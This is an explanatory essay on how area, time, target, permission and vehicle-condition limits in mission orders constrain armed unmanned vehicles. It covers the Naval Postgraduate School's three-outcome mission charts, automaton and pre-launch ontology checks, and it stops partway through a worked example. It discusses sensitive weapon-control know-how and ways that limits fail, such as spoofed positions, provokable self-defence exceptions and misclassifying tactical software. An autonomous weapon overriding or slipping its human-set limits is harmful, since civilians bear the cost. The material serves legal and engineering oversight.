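# Area, time and permission limits in mission orders for armed unmanned vehicles

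## How a restriction in an order limits a machine

An armed unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle that carries weapons and has no one aboard. People steer many of these vehicles by remote control throughout a mission. Others navigate on their own, and some are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. In every case, a commander gives a mission order with the goals, their sequence and the restrictions. A constraint is a restriction that must hold while the vehicle pursues a goal.

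Restrictions in an order matter most when nobody can communicate with the vehicle. Enemies jam radio links, and a submerged vehicle may be out of contact for most of its voyage. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School argue in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (2017) that no-fly zones, time limits and permission requirements in the orders let people keep legal and ethical control without constant communication. Whether they are right depends first on how a single line in an order can limit what a machine does.

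### One order, five restrictions

Suppose a commander orders an armed drone to search a rural district, ten kilometres on a side, for air-defence radars, attack any it finds, and return. This hypothetical drone cruises at 100 kilometres an hour and carries fuel for ten hours. The order names the district only as part of the goal, so nothing yet forbids the drone to leave it, for instance to follow a radar whose crew has loaded it onto a truck. The drone could fly 500 kilometres in any direction and still get home, so it could reach about 785,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Turkey.

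The commander then adds restrictions. An area limit keeps the drone inside the district, except for a corridor to and from base, and outside a 500-metre circle around a clinic. This rules out almost the whole map, so the drone can't pursue the truck. The drone may not fire after 06:00, when farm workers are in the fields, but it may still fly and take pictures. A target list limits attacks to two radar models. A watch officer must approve each shot, so an enemy who jams the link also stops the drone from firing. Finally, the drone must hold fire and return to base if its position estimate could be wrong by more than 50 metres or if a camera fails.

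Let A be the set of everything the drone could do, and let C₁ to C₅ be the sets of actions that each restriction allows. The order then permits only the actions in A ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃ ∩ C₄ ∩ C₅. A further restriction can only shrink that set or leave it unchanged. It cannot make the drone better at telling a radar from a grain silo. The set can also become empty, for example if the only way home crosses a zone that the drone may not enter, so whoever writes the order has to make sure that some permitted action always remains.

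*Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*, an essay by the US Navy officer McGeehan on commanding autonomous systems, favours mission-type orders over scripting every turn and shot. A mission-type order gives the purpose of an operation and leaves the method to the subordinate. For a machine, the commander would have to put intent, objectives, constraints and restraints into succinct instructions. (US planners often call a required action a constraint and a forbidden one a restraint; the Naval Postgraduate School researchers use "constraint" for both.) McGeehan concedes that where the instructions do not cover a case, the system can do no better than its algorithms allow. A lieutenant who finds a school bus beside the radar will reconsider, but the drone in the example has no rule about buses and will fire unless the watch officer notices the bus in the picture.

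### What the law asks of the person who gives the order

Three rules of the law of armed conflict apply here. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and calling off an attack when the facts change. Militaries also issue their own rules of engagement, which tell their forces when and how they may use force and often forbid things that the law would allow.

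A person has to apply these rules, which is awkward with an autonomous weapon because its user does not pick the particular target, moment or place. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that before activating such a weapon, commanders must judge whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the entire area and period in which it is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC holds that they can do this only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. No staff could vouch for every strike the invented drone might make in ten hours over an area the size of Turkey, but a staff with fresh photographs might manage it for 100 square kilometres of farmland before dawn.

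The constraint keeps the machine within circumstances that a person has already judged, but does not itself apply the law. The ICRC argues that legal definitions of a military objective "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". The constraint works better for some targets than others. An air-defence radar is a military objective by its nature and will very probably still be one an hour after launch, but a truck or a house becomes one only through its use and can stop being one while the drone is in the air.

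### Five kinds of constraint

The five restrictions on the drone each stand for a kind that recurs in orders for all sorts of vehicles.

| Kind | Example | What the vehicle must sense |
|---|---|---|
| Area | An armed boat must stay two nautical miles from a fishing port. | Its own position relative to a mapped boundary; for a limit on firing, the target's position too |
| Time | A patrol drone may fire only between 22:00 and 04:00. | The time, from a clock that has not drifted |
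| Type of target | A ground vehicle may fire at tanks and at nothing else. | Shape, heat, sound or radio emissions, to compare with a stored profile |
| Permission | A submarine must surface and obtain approval before it attacks. | A message from the authorised person, with proof that it is genuine |
| Condition of the vehicle | A drone must break off if its navigation error passes 50 metres or a camera fails. | Its own navigation error and the health of its sensors |

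Some restrictions in the table are much harder to implement than others. A clock is cheap and reliable, but recognising a tank through smoke is expensive and unreliable, and even perfect recognition would not settle whether an attack is lawful. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, points out that a person's behaviour or an object's use can quickly change its legal protection, while a target profile contains only technical features. The report therefore does not accept target profiles alone as a sufficient safeguard. If civilians drive the same model of vehicle as the enemy, somebody also has to keep those civilians out of the area.

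Limits on the vehicle's condition support the other four kinds of limit. An area limit is only as reliable as the vehicle's estimate of its position, so an enemy who feeds it false satellite signals can shift the boundary in practice without changing the order. A limit on navigation error catches this only if the vehicle has a second way to detect that its position estimate is wrong.

In an earlier paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) treat constraints as boundaries on action within ordinary orders. They insist that each constraint be checkable with a yes-or-no answer, which may come from a supervising person, a simulation before launch, or sensors on board. "Avoid excessive civilian harm" fails this test for any present-day sensor. "Do not fire within 500 metres of a hospital on this map"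 passes, but it protects only hospitals marked on the map and would miss a clinic that opened last week.

Militaries already rely on several kinds of restriction at once. SIPRI found that every existing autonomous weapon allowed a person to set where, when and for how long it could operate, and against which types of target. SIPRI also lists limits on the weapon's effects, which a crew partly sets when it chooses the type and number of munitions to load. The ICRC says forces typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching in real time. It adds that forces have begun to loosen these limits.

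Landmines show the risk of relying on one kind of limit. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon with a nearly perfect area limit, since it never moves. But it has no time limit unless someone builds one in, and anything heavy enough sets it off. According to SIPRI, armies put fences and warning signs around minefields, but these did not protect civilians well enough, and states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

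### The same limits on human crews

None of these restrictions is unique to machines. *Joint Fire Support* (2019), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on coordinating artillery, naval and air fire, defines a no-fire area as one that prohibits fires "or their effects". The headquarters that established the area may approve an exception for a particular mission, and a commander whose force is attacked from inside it may return fire with the minimum force needed for defence. A restrictive fire area allows fires within specific restrictions, which a unit may exceed only after coordinating with the headquarters that set them. In a free-fire area, units can fire without further coordination, but the law and the rules of engagement still apply.

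Planners mark these areas on the map with a start time and sometimes an end time. They also keep a no-strike list of protected places. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that civilians may die if a staff fails to mark the places on that list as areas on the map. A drone's orders could omit protected places in the same way.

Air-defence crews also work under a weapons control status, which a commander declares for a given area and time. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), its field manual on air and missile defence, lists three. Under "weapons hold" a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a proper order. Under "weapons tight" it may fire at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. A crew may therefore fire at an unidentified aircraft under "free" but not under "tight". Whoever writes a target restriction for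 a machine must likewise decide in advance whether the machine may fire when its sensors give no clear identification, as will often happen.

Human forces also need permission to engage targets. That authority starts with the joint force commander, who may delegate it. Under centralised control, an air-defence unit must ask a higher headquarters before each engagement. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors the unit and intervenes only in exceptional cases. According to the U.S. Army, if the unit loses all communications, its commander takes full responsibility and continues to fight under the existing rules of engagement, weapons control status and earlier directives.

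That last provision is the nearest human precedent for a vehicle with a lost link, but it fits only partly. The unit has an officer on the spot who can take on the responsibility, whereas responsibility for the vehicle's actions has to stay with the people who wrote and approved its orders. The self-defence exception also transfers badly. It exists to save a crew, so there is little justification for extending it to a vehicle without one. Programming it into the vehicle would also give the enemy a way to provoke fire into a no-fire area.

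### When a limit acts, how firmly, and on what

Two orders with the same wording can restrict a machine very differently, partly because the limit may take effect at different times. If planning software only draws a route around a forbidden zone, the limit is applied only before launch. Wind, a detour around bad weather or a navigation fault can then carry the vehicle into the zone without triggering any response on board. A run-time check repeatedly compares the vehicle's position with the boundary during the mission and triggers a response, so it detects these deviations if the sensors are right.

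A hardware limit works even if the plan or the sensors are poor. A gun turret bolted to a wall, for example, cannot leave its position. Crews on US warships have used removable firing devices as a similar safeguard. The U.S. Navy's *Weapon Posture 1*, an old training slide, describes a state of readiness in which these mechanical or electrical devices are in place and the fire-control system may track and engage automatically at the command's discretion. Even then, somebody has to take a further step before a weapon can fire. With the device removed, a software error should not be enough to launch anything. The companion slide, the U.S. Navy's *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose*, traces the scheme to the Saratoga incident of 1992, when the carrier USS Saratoga hit a Turkish destroyer with missiles by mistake. It also counts more than 15 major weapons accidents and incidents since the scheme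 began, so the barrier has not prevented them all. Hardware limits are also inflexible, since nobody can refit a firing device on a drone 300 kilometres away.

A limit may also block an action outright or merely count against it. Planning software often scores each possible action by its value V(a). With a blocking limit, the software picks the action with the highest V(a) among those the limit allows. With a weighed limit, it picks the action with the highest V(a) − λ·v(a), where v(a) measures the violation and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose success is worth 100 points, and the chance of success is 40 per cent on a route around a zone and 80 per cent on a route through it. With a penalty of 30 points for entering, the route through scores 50 against 40 for the detour, so the vehicle enters. With a penalty of 50, it goes around. But even that penalty is not a ban, because if the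 target is worth 200 points, the route through scores 110 against 80 and the vehicle enters again.

The law contains both forms of restriction. Distinction bars attacks on civilians, while proportionality requires a human being to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. A commander who has done that weighing before launch can still give the machine the result as a bar, by setting a place or time in which it may not fire. Such a bar sometimes makes the mission fail when a small breach would have been harmless.

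US doctrine has separate measures for limiting movement and limiting firing. A no-fly area keeps aircraft out of a block of airspace unless the proper authority lets them in. Unmanned aircraft, like any others, need authorisation from the owning organisation before they enter a restricted operations zone. Neither measure by itself stops a drone outside the boundary from firing a missile across it. A no-fire area does, but it still allows an armed drone to fly overhead.

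A vehicle can respect a no-fly area by comparing its own position with the boundary, but to respect a no-fire area it has to work out where its weapon could do harm. Suppose the weapon throws fragments 100 metres and may land 20 metres off its aim point, and the target's position is uncertain by 50 metres. In the worst case these distances add up, so the vehicle must not fire at any target whose estimated position is within 170 metres of the boundary, however far the vehicle itself is from the area.

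## Missions written as flow charts with three outcomes

A human crew that may not continue with its task would ask headquarters what to do next or use its own judgement, but an unmanned vehicle that has lost its communications link with its operators has only its orders. Brutzman, Blais, Davis and McGhee at the Naval Postgraduate School therefore write a mission as a flow chart in which every goal can end in success, failure, or a constraint that the vehicle is about to break. Each ending has its own arrow to the next goal. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018) presents the design. The draft that they submitted to the journal in January 2017, listed among the project's papers in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, contains the mathematics and a worked example.

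### From Phoenix to Aries

The design grew out of work on two unmanned submarines. The school began building Phoenix, which was about 1.8 metres long, in 1990 and tested it at sea in the mid-1990s. The researchers wrote its top-level software in Prolog, a language in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof. To start a mission, the operator in effect asked whether the rules, facts and goals allowed the mission script to be carried out, and the search for an answer produced the submarine's actions. All its missions in the water succeeded. But nobody could work through everything the search might produce, so nobody could show in advance that a mission was correct.

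Aries replaced Phoenix in the early 2000s, and its missions were finite-state machines, which are programs that are always in one of a fixed number of states and move between them by fixed rules. According to Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, the researchers could prove the Aries missions correct by going through every possible outcome. McGhee (2014), in *A Short Essay on the Suitability of Implemented Turing Machines*, recalls that the group first thought Prolog's inference essential but came to believe that flow charts could express all such missions, and that almost anyone used to writing orders or procedure manuals could read the charts.

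Neither submarine had ethical constraints in its software, so the sea trials are evidence for the layered software and finite-state missions, but not for the constraints. The group added those later, in simulation. In 2012 it put a yes-or-no question about ethical execution before each goal. In 2013 Brutzman and colleagues treated a constraint violation as an ordinary task failure, but suggested a separate third outcome, which the 2017 draft adopted. By 2020 the group had reported demonstrations of the third outcome only in simulation.

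### Captain, watch officers and crew

The group calls its software architecture the Rational Behavior Model. It has three levels, which follow the chain of command on a crewed submarine.

The strategic level corresponds to the captain. It chooses the next goal by logic alone and does not track time or position. The tactical level corresponds to the watch officers. It turns "search Area A" into courses, depths and sonar settings. It also maintains the vehicle's picture of its surroundings, so it is the first level to detect a threatened constraint. The execution level corresponds to the junior crew and operates the rudders, diving planes, thrusters and sensors in real time.

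The tactical level can only execute commands from one fixed list and reply to the strategic level above it from another. McGhee, Brutzman and Davis (2012), in *Recursive Goal Refinement and Iterative Task Abstraction for Top-Level Control*, call this arrangement "totally authoritarian". It makes a mission easy to rehearse, because a person at a keyboard can stand in for the whole vehicle by typing the replies. The drawback is that the reply indicates that a constraint ended the search, but not which constraint.

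### Five goals and six constraints

The group's standard example is a "search and sample" mission for an unmanned submarine.

| Goal | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take an environmental sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet a second vehicle in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission abort |

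*Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robotic Vehicles* (Davis, Brutzman and colleagues, 2016) lists the following six constraints, some of which apply to the whole mission and others only to certain goals.

| Constraint | Applies to |
|---|---|
| 1. Navigational accuracy stays within acceptable limits | All goals |
| 2. All safety equipment works | All goals |
| 3. All mission systems work | Goals 1 to 3 |
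| 4. The vehicle stays 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes, or at least 20 metres deep | Goals 1 to 4 |
| 5. The vehicle can detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres | All goals |
| 6. The vehicle stays at least 1,000 metres from any surface vessel it detects | Goals 1 to 4 |

Constraint 4 offers a choice, so a submarine at 25 metres may pass under a shipping lane. Constraint 1 still needs a number before a sensor reading can show whether it is met. Davis and colleagues also list a seventh constraint, a minimum depth of 20 metres during Goal 5. If that goal includes surfacing for recovery, the submarine must break this constraint to finish its mission.

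### A run that ends on a constraint

Suppose the submarine is searching Area A at a depth of 15 metres, 1,200 metres from a shipping lane, and a current pushes it towards the lane. At 1,050 metres from the lane, the tactical software predicts that the submarine will soon cross the 1,000-metre line. The submarine can't obey Constraint 4 by diving to 20 metres because the seabed here is at 18 metres, and it can't hold its search pattern against the current, so it breaks off the search and replies "constraint".

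In the group's published test runs, a constraint at Goal 1 leads to Goal 4. The submarine leaves for Area C without taking its sample or searching Area B. Constraint 4 still applies on the way, so the tactical software has to find a route that keeps clear of the lane. One simulated run began with a constraint in Area A. The rendezvous then succeeded, but a second constraint ended the return to base and the mission aborted.

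A fault on board has a different effect because it stays with the submarine from one goal to the next. If poor navigation ended the search, the same constraint will also end the rendezvous and the return to base. Another published run shows this pattern, with three constraint outcomes in a row followed by an abort. Since Constraint 1 covers all goals, a submarine that is unsure of its position may not even try to go home. That may be right near a busy harbour but wrong in an empty sea. The writer of the order must also decide what the vehicle physically does when it aborts, since a submarine can surface and wait but an aeroplane can't stop in the air.

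### Why a constraint is not a failure

In the example, a failed search of Area A leads to a search of Area B, which makes sense if the submarine found nothing. But a chart with only two outcomes would also send it to Area B if it broke off because it was drifting towards shipping, when moving on makes much less sense. A third arrow lets the planner choose a more cautious response in that case. The draft compares this with exception handling in programming, where unexpected conditions get their own instructions.

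Giving violations their own outcome also helps after the mission. Brutzman and colleagues suggested in 2013 that it might let reviewers trace, from the log, whether a vehicle had complied with its legal and ethical limits. Reviewers can't tell this from a log that records every violation as "failed".

All the constraints on a goal share one arrow, so breaking any of them leads to the same next step. A failed sonar and a nearby fishing boat need different responses, which the chart in the example cannot provide. The planner could split the goal or add more outcomes, but either change would mean more runs to test.

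Brutzman and colleagues have also loosened the meaning of the third outcome, "constraint". In their 2017 position paper, it can mean that continuing would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the vehicle cannot tell whether it has succeeded, whereas the draft counts a time-out as a failure. Someone reading a log that uses the wider meaning can no longer tell whether a legal or ethical limit was involved.

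Later charts have default arrows too. In *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019), if a goal has no failure arrow, the mission follows the success arrow when the goal fails. If a goal has no arrow for the third outcome, now called an exception, the mission goes to a general exception state if there is one and otherwise follows the failure arrow. These defaults keep large charts readable, but they also mean that the vehicle carries on when a planner forgets an arrow, whereas the draft expected planners to consider every outcome explicitly.

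### The Mission Execution Automaton

McGhee, Brutzman and Davis (2011), in *A Universal Multiphase Mission Execution Automaton (MEA) with Prolog Implementation*, introduced the mathematical machine behind these charts. The 2017 draft defines it as

M = (Q, Γi, Γr, b, δ, γ, q₀, F)

where

- Q is the finite set of states. In the example these are the five goals plus "mission complete" and "mission abort".
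- Γi is the set of commands that the strategic level can send, such as "search Area A".
- Γr is the finite set of replies, here success, failure and constraint.
- b is a blank command in Γi, which calls nothing. Since no reply can follow, the machine stays in its current state.
- δ: (Q \ F) × Γr → Q is the transition function. It takes the current state, unless that state is final, and the reply, and gives the next state.
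- γ: Q → Γi gives the command that belongs to each state.
- q₀ is the initial state, here Goal 1.
- F is the set of final states, here "mission complete" and "mission abort".

In state q, the machine sends the command γ(q), waits for a reply r, and moves to state δ(q, r). It repeats this until it reaches a state in F. In the example, γ(Goal 1) is "search Area A", and δ(Goal 1, constraint) is Goal 4.

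The researchers add a set C of constraints and a function τ that assigns a subset of C to each state. They then adjust Γi and γ so that each command takes account of its constraints. With the six constraints above, τ(Goal 1) contains all six, τ(Goal 4) contains 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and τ(Goal 5) contains only 1, 2 and 5. The strategic level depends on the tactical level to test every constraint and report the result.

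The researchers present the automaton as an extension of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. A Turing machine is a finite-state machine with an unlimited memory tape. They replace the tape with any outside agent, human or robot, that takes commands and returns replies from fixed lists. In principle, such a machine can compute anything a computer can. However, the version they recommend for the top level of a vehicle has no loops and does not use a tape, so it can do no more than a decision tree on paper. For a commander, this version matters more than the general one because it can be tested. It is also short. In one Prolog version, the engine that runs any mission takes 14 lines and the orders for this mission take 28.

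### How many runs a tester must go through

A tester rehearses a mission by giving the replies in every possible order. To count the runs, let Nₖ be the number of different reply sequences from Goal k to the end, and work backwards. With two outcomes the sums are:

- N₅ = 2, because either reply ends the mission.
- N₄ = 2 × N₅ = 4, because both replies lead to Goal 5.
- N₃ = 2 × N₄ = 8.
- N₂ = N₃ + N₅ = 10, because success leads to Goal 3 and failure to Goal 5.
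- N₁ = N₂ + N₃ = 18.

McGhee and colleagues went through the 2011 orders in this way and called exhaustive testing "possible, though tedious".

With three outcomes, N₅ is 3 and N₄ is 9. A constraint at Goal 1 leads to Goal 4, so N₁ = N₂ + N₃ + N₄. The remaining counts depend on where the constraint arrows from Goals 2 and 3 go. If Goal 2's leads home to Goal 5 and Goal 3's leads to Goal 4, then N₃ = 27, N₂ = 27 + 3 + 3 = 33, and N₁ = 33 + 27 + 9 = 69. Other choices without loops give an N₁ between 51 and 93. The third outcome makes the test roughly three to five times as long, but it still takes no more than an afternoon.

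The number of sequences to test grows quickly with the length of the mission. In a plain chain, where each of the three replies leads to the next goal, n goals have 3ⁿ sequences, so five goals have 243 and eight have 6,561. At half a minute per sequence, testing the eight-goal chain would take about 55 hours. McGhee and colleagues put the practical limit for a human tester at five or six phases, and they assumed only two replies per question.

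The group's own tests show that a mistake can go unnoticed even when there are few runs to check. In *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*, Brutzman, McGhee and Davis (2012) first dropped the questions whose answers made no difference to what followed, which left six runs. They then added a question before each goal, asking whether it could be executed ethically. Their written rule sent the vehicle to Goal 4 if it could not ethically search Area A. They reported 19 possible sequences, examined them all, and agreed that the program contained the constraints correctly.

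The printed program has only 18. A "no" to the ethics question at any of Goals 2 to 5 aborts the mission, so N₅ = 3, N₄ = 1 + 3 = 4, N₃ = 1 + 4 = 5 and N₂ = 1 + 5 + 3 = 9. Goal 1 leads to Goal 4 after a refusal, Goal 2 after success and Goal 3 after failure, which gives 4 + 9 + 5 = 18. But in the first printed test log, the refused search of Area A leads to the search of Area B, which is Goal 3, instead of Goal 4. That makes the total 5 + 9 + 5 = 19. The researchers apparently tested and approved a version with a wrong arrow. The 2013 paper reprints the log next to the rule it contradicts. The 2017 draft has the correct arrow.

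The mistake did no harm in a simulation, but it concerned the kind of rule that the method is meant to secure. An exhaustive test produces every case, but a person still has to compare each one with the written order. A tester can check the program against the chart more quickly by checking each arrow once. This is enough because a finite-state machine's next step depends only on its current state and the latest reply. The three-outcome mission has 5 × 3 = 15 arrows, which software could compare with the chart in an instant.

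Reading whole runs is still useful because it shows whether the order itself makes sense. After their six runs in 2012, the researchers wondered why a submarine that fails to get a sample in Area A should go home rather than try Area B. They concluded that only a higher authority could tell whether this was a mistake. The flow chart arrow that sends the submarine home also leaves the second vehicle waiting for it in Area C.

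Neither kind of test checks the numbers inside a goal. The draft describes one search order as keeping the submarine between 25 and 50 metres deep, but the code printed with it allows 75. Every arrow in the chart could be correct and the submarine could still go 25 metres too deep. This mismatch appears even though the draft requires that nothing alter the meaning of an order between approval and execution. The design also includes a separate check of the orders with an ontology, a formal vocabulary that software can search for contradictions.

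### Loops and time-outs

The researchers ban loops from the strategic level. If a failed search of Area A led back to the same search, the vehicle could fail any number of times before moving on, and no finite list of runs would cover every case. The mission might also never end. For similar reasons, they ban goals that the mission can never reach and non-final states that it can never leave.

The tactical level needs loops. In the draft's example, the submarine searches an area full of uncharted hazards cell by cell. It moves into an open cell, looks for its target, and goes on to the next unexplored cell. At a dead end, it backs up and marks the cell it has left as a virtual obstacle. This method, depth-first search, always finishes if the area is finite, but nobody can test it on every possible seabed. Testers can only check that every branch in the code works as intended.

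A time limit reduces part of this uncertainty. If a search runs past its maximum time, the tactical level stops it and reports failure, an outcome the chart already has an arrow for. If the five goals have time limits T₁ to T₅, the mission lasts at most T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + T₄ + T₅, because the chart has no loops and the vehicle attempts each goal at most once. This limit holds however badly the search software performs, provided the clock and the code that stops the search work.

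The time-out does not protect against a wrong reply. If the submarine's position estimate is off by 1,200 metres, the tactical level may report a successful search at a supposedly safe 1,000 metres from the shipping lane when the submarine is actually 200 metres inside it. The strategic level will then order the sample, as the tested chart prescribes. Exhaustive testing shows what the vehicle will do after each reply, but not whether the reply will be correct.

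The group's later work loosens the ban on loops. Brutzman and McGhee's chart for tracking a lifeboat lets human controllers send the vehicle back to an earlier task, a step labelled "algorithm adjust, not unbounded looping". The 2020 report lists conditions that should end any repetition, such as a maximum number of rounds, a deadline or low power. With a maximum of ten rounds, a planner could in principle draw the loop as ten copies of the same goal. The chart would again be finite, but far too long for a person to test run by run.

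### The case against inference at the top

Phoenix worked out its actions from rules and facts, and the researchers now advise against this for the top level of any vehicle that could kill. They argue in the draft that the rules and facts act as axioms, from which the vehicle in effect tries to prove that it can reach all its goals while respecting all the constraints. If the axioms contain a hidden contradiction, the vehicle's behaviour becomes unpredictable. Nobody can test such a system exhaustively, so nobody can reasonably accept responsibility for what it does. Davis and colleagues use the term "HAL effect", after the computer in the film *2001*, for a robot that reasons from general principles and produces outcomes its users cannot predict.

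The draft supports this with the incorrect claim that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that integer arithmetic cannot have an axiomatic basis. Arithmetic does have axioms, and mathematicians use them routinely. Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a mechanical procedure, and covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, then there are statements about those numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

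A mission with five goals, six constraints and a finite map doesn't need all of arithmetic. If the planner describes it with a finite list of yes-or-no conditions, a computer can settle any question about it by trying every combination. Full Prolog is powerful enough to bring the problem back, because a careless set of rules can make its search loop forever. The draft also makes this better point, warning that systems based on predicate logic are in general undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer every question about them. That is a reason to choose a restricted logic, as the researchers do when they check orders before launch.

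A stronger objection to inference than the one from Gödel is the practical one that no commander could read through every case before signing the order. With 30 independent yes-or-no facts, a rule-based mission can face 2³⁰ combinations, just over a billion, and its next action may depend on which one holds. Software might check them all, but a commander could not, whereas a chart with 15 arrows takes a few minutes to read.

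The chart is inflexible because it covers only the cases that its author foresaw, at the level of detail that three replies allow. Marine Technology News' *A New Age for Underwater Autonomy* describes the opposite approach, an MIT programming method that lets underwater vehicles form their own mission plans with minimal human input, because planning these missions by hand takes so much time and money. That seems reasonable for a seabed survey, where a poor plan mostly wastes battery, but it is much harder to accept for a vehicle that carries weapons.

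The researchers accept artificial intelligence at the tactical level, even in experimental form, arguing that the flow chart accounts for success, failure and constraint whatever happens at that level. But the tactical level also determines which of the three outcomes it reports. If a neural network there misclassifies a fishing boat as a wave, Constraint 6 does not trigger, and the submarine continues its search less than 1,000 metres from the boat.

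## Checking the orders before launch

An order can contain a typing error, require a sensor that the vehicle doesn't have, or send it against a target that nobody may lawfully attack, even when someone has followed every arrow in the order's flow chart and knows what the vehicle will do after each reply. Suppose an order tells an armed boat to attack every vessel it finds in a harbour between 22:00 and 04:00. The order contains no contradiction, and the boat has the radar and weapons it needs, but the order is unlawful because fishing crews use the harbour at night.

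A staff therefore has three questions to answer before launch: whether the orders are consistent, whether this particular vehicle can carry them out, and whether they are lawful and wise. The Naval Postgraduate School researchers use five checks, which address some of these questions much more than others.

| Check | Are the orders consistent? | Can this vehicle carry them out? | Are they lawful and wise? |
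|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax checking | Finds malformed entries and impossible numbers | No | No |
| Logical checking | Finds contradictions between statements | Compares the order with the abilities that someone has entered for the vehicle | No |
| Queries | Find loops and show where each goal leads | Could list missing abilities | Could list missing constraints |
| Rehearsal by a person | Shows every sequence of goals | No, because the person plays the vehicle | Yes, if the person knows the law and the area |
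| Simulation | Shows conflicts that arise only in motion | Tests the vehicle as the model describes it | Shows consequences for a person to judge |

### A fixed vocabulary for orders

The researchers write orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which both people and machines can read. Aries already took its missions in this language. AVCL uses XML, a text format in which a label marks each piece of data. A separate file, the schema, defines which labels an order may contain, how they may nest, and what values each may take. Software checks each order against the schema and rejects any order that contains a misspelled goal, a word where a number belongs, or a number outside the permitted range.

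*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) lists the vocabulary's twelve kinds of goal, including Search, Patrol, Rendezvous, Jam, Demolish and Attack. Attack means using firepower and manoeuvre "to close with and destroy an enemy". The rest of the order must specify who counts as an enemy, because the definition does not.

Syntax checking can't detect a wrong value if that value is permitted. The search order that allowed a depth of 75 metres instead of 50 would pass, because both are ordinary depths for a submarine. The same printed order labels one coordinate "latitude" and the other "y". A schema that requires "longitude" would catch that mistake, which is much less dangerous than the wrong depth.

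Officers can also misread a valid word. Brutzman and colleagues concede in their August 2020 report that planners had used the goal SampleEnvironment for scanning the sea for vessels. An officer may well take it to mean collecting seawater. They also concede that MonitorTransmissions needs to distinguish sending from receiving.

A mission order can have correct syntax without setting any limits. In March 2020, Brutzman and colleagues showed a naval working group a simplified AVCL order that contained the five goals of the search-and-sample mission, no constraints, and arrows only for success and failure. They noted beside it that the format still needed a check of "ethical, logical consistency".

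### The rules of the Mission Execution Ontology

That check uses the Mission Execution Ontology, whose original rules Davis wrote. A conversion program first breaks the AVCL order into statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. In a mission to rescue a sailor who has fallen overboard, one statement links the goal "launch" to "transit and search" as its next goal on success. A reasoner, a program that derives what follows from a set of statements and rules, then looks for contradictions.

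The ontology describes missions, goals and their requirements, vehicles and their features, and constraints. Under its structural rules, for example, a mission starts with exactly one goal, and each outcome of a goal leads to at most one next goal. Five other rules matter most for constraints. Below, M is a mission, V a vehicle, C a constraint, G a goal and F a feature of a vehicle, such as a sonar. The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", ∀ means "for every", and ¬ means "not".

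| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| M6 | A vehicle cannot perform a mission unless it can identify every constraint on it. | performableBy(M, V) → ∀C [hasConstraint(M, C) → canIdentify(V, C)] |
| M7 | A vehicle cannot perform a mission unless it is capable of every goal in it. | performableBy(M, V) → ∀G [includes(M, G) → hasCapability(V, G)] |
| V4 | If a vehicle has a feature that can test a constraint, the vehicle can identify that constraint. | hasFeature(V, F) ∧ canTest(F, C) → canIdentify(V, C) |
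| C3 | A constraint on a mission applies to every goal in the mission. | appliesTo(C, M) ∧ includes(M, G) → appliesTo(C, G) |
| G7 | No goal may follow itself. | ¬follows(G, G) |

To "identify" a constraint here means to recognise when the vehicle is about to break it.

G7 forbids a goal from following itself. Another rule makes "follows" carry over from goal to goal, so if Goal 2 follows Goal 1 and Goal 3 follows Goal 2, then Goal 3 also follows Goal 1. Together, the two rules ban loops, because an arrow from Goal 3 back to Goal 1 would make Goal 1 follow itself. The researchers could not put G7 into the ontology because they wrote it in the Web Ontology Language, which limits which rules a designer can use to guarantee that the reasoner finishes. A designer can let a relation carry over from goal to goal or forbid it from linking a goal to itself, but not both. A separate program or query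 has to find the loops.

C3 needs care too. M6 covers only constraints on the mission as a whole, so it would miss one that a planner has attached to a single goal. The researchers therefore suggest another rule, under which a constraint on any goal also counts as a constraint on the mission. But if the software does not distinguish "the mission has this constraint" from "this constraint applies to the mission", C3 then applies the constraint to every goal. In the search-and-sample mission, the limit on approaching shipping lanes covers Goals 1 to 4 but not the return to the recovery position. With both rules in force, it would cover the return as well, and a submarine whose only way home crosses a shallow lane could not return. The ontology would need separate relations for a constraint that applies somewhere in a mission and one that applies throughout it.

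### A submarine that can't detect ships

Suppose a planner gives the search-and-sample mission to a small submarine that has a navigation unit, a depth gauge and a sonar that looks straight down to map the seabed. Constraint 5 requires the vehicle to be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres throughout the mission. The check should then go as follows:

1. Constraint 5 applies to the mission, so by C3 it applies to all five goals.
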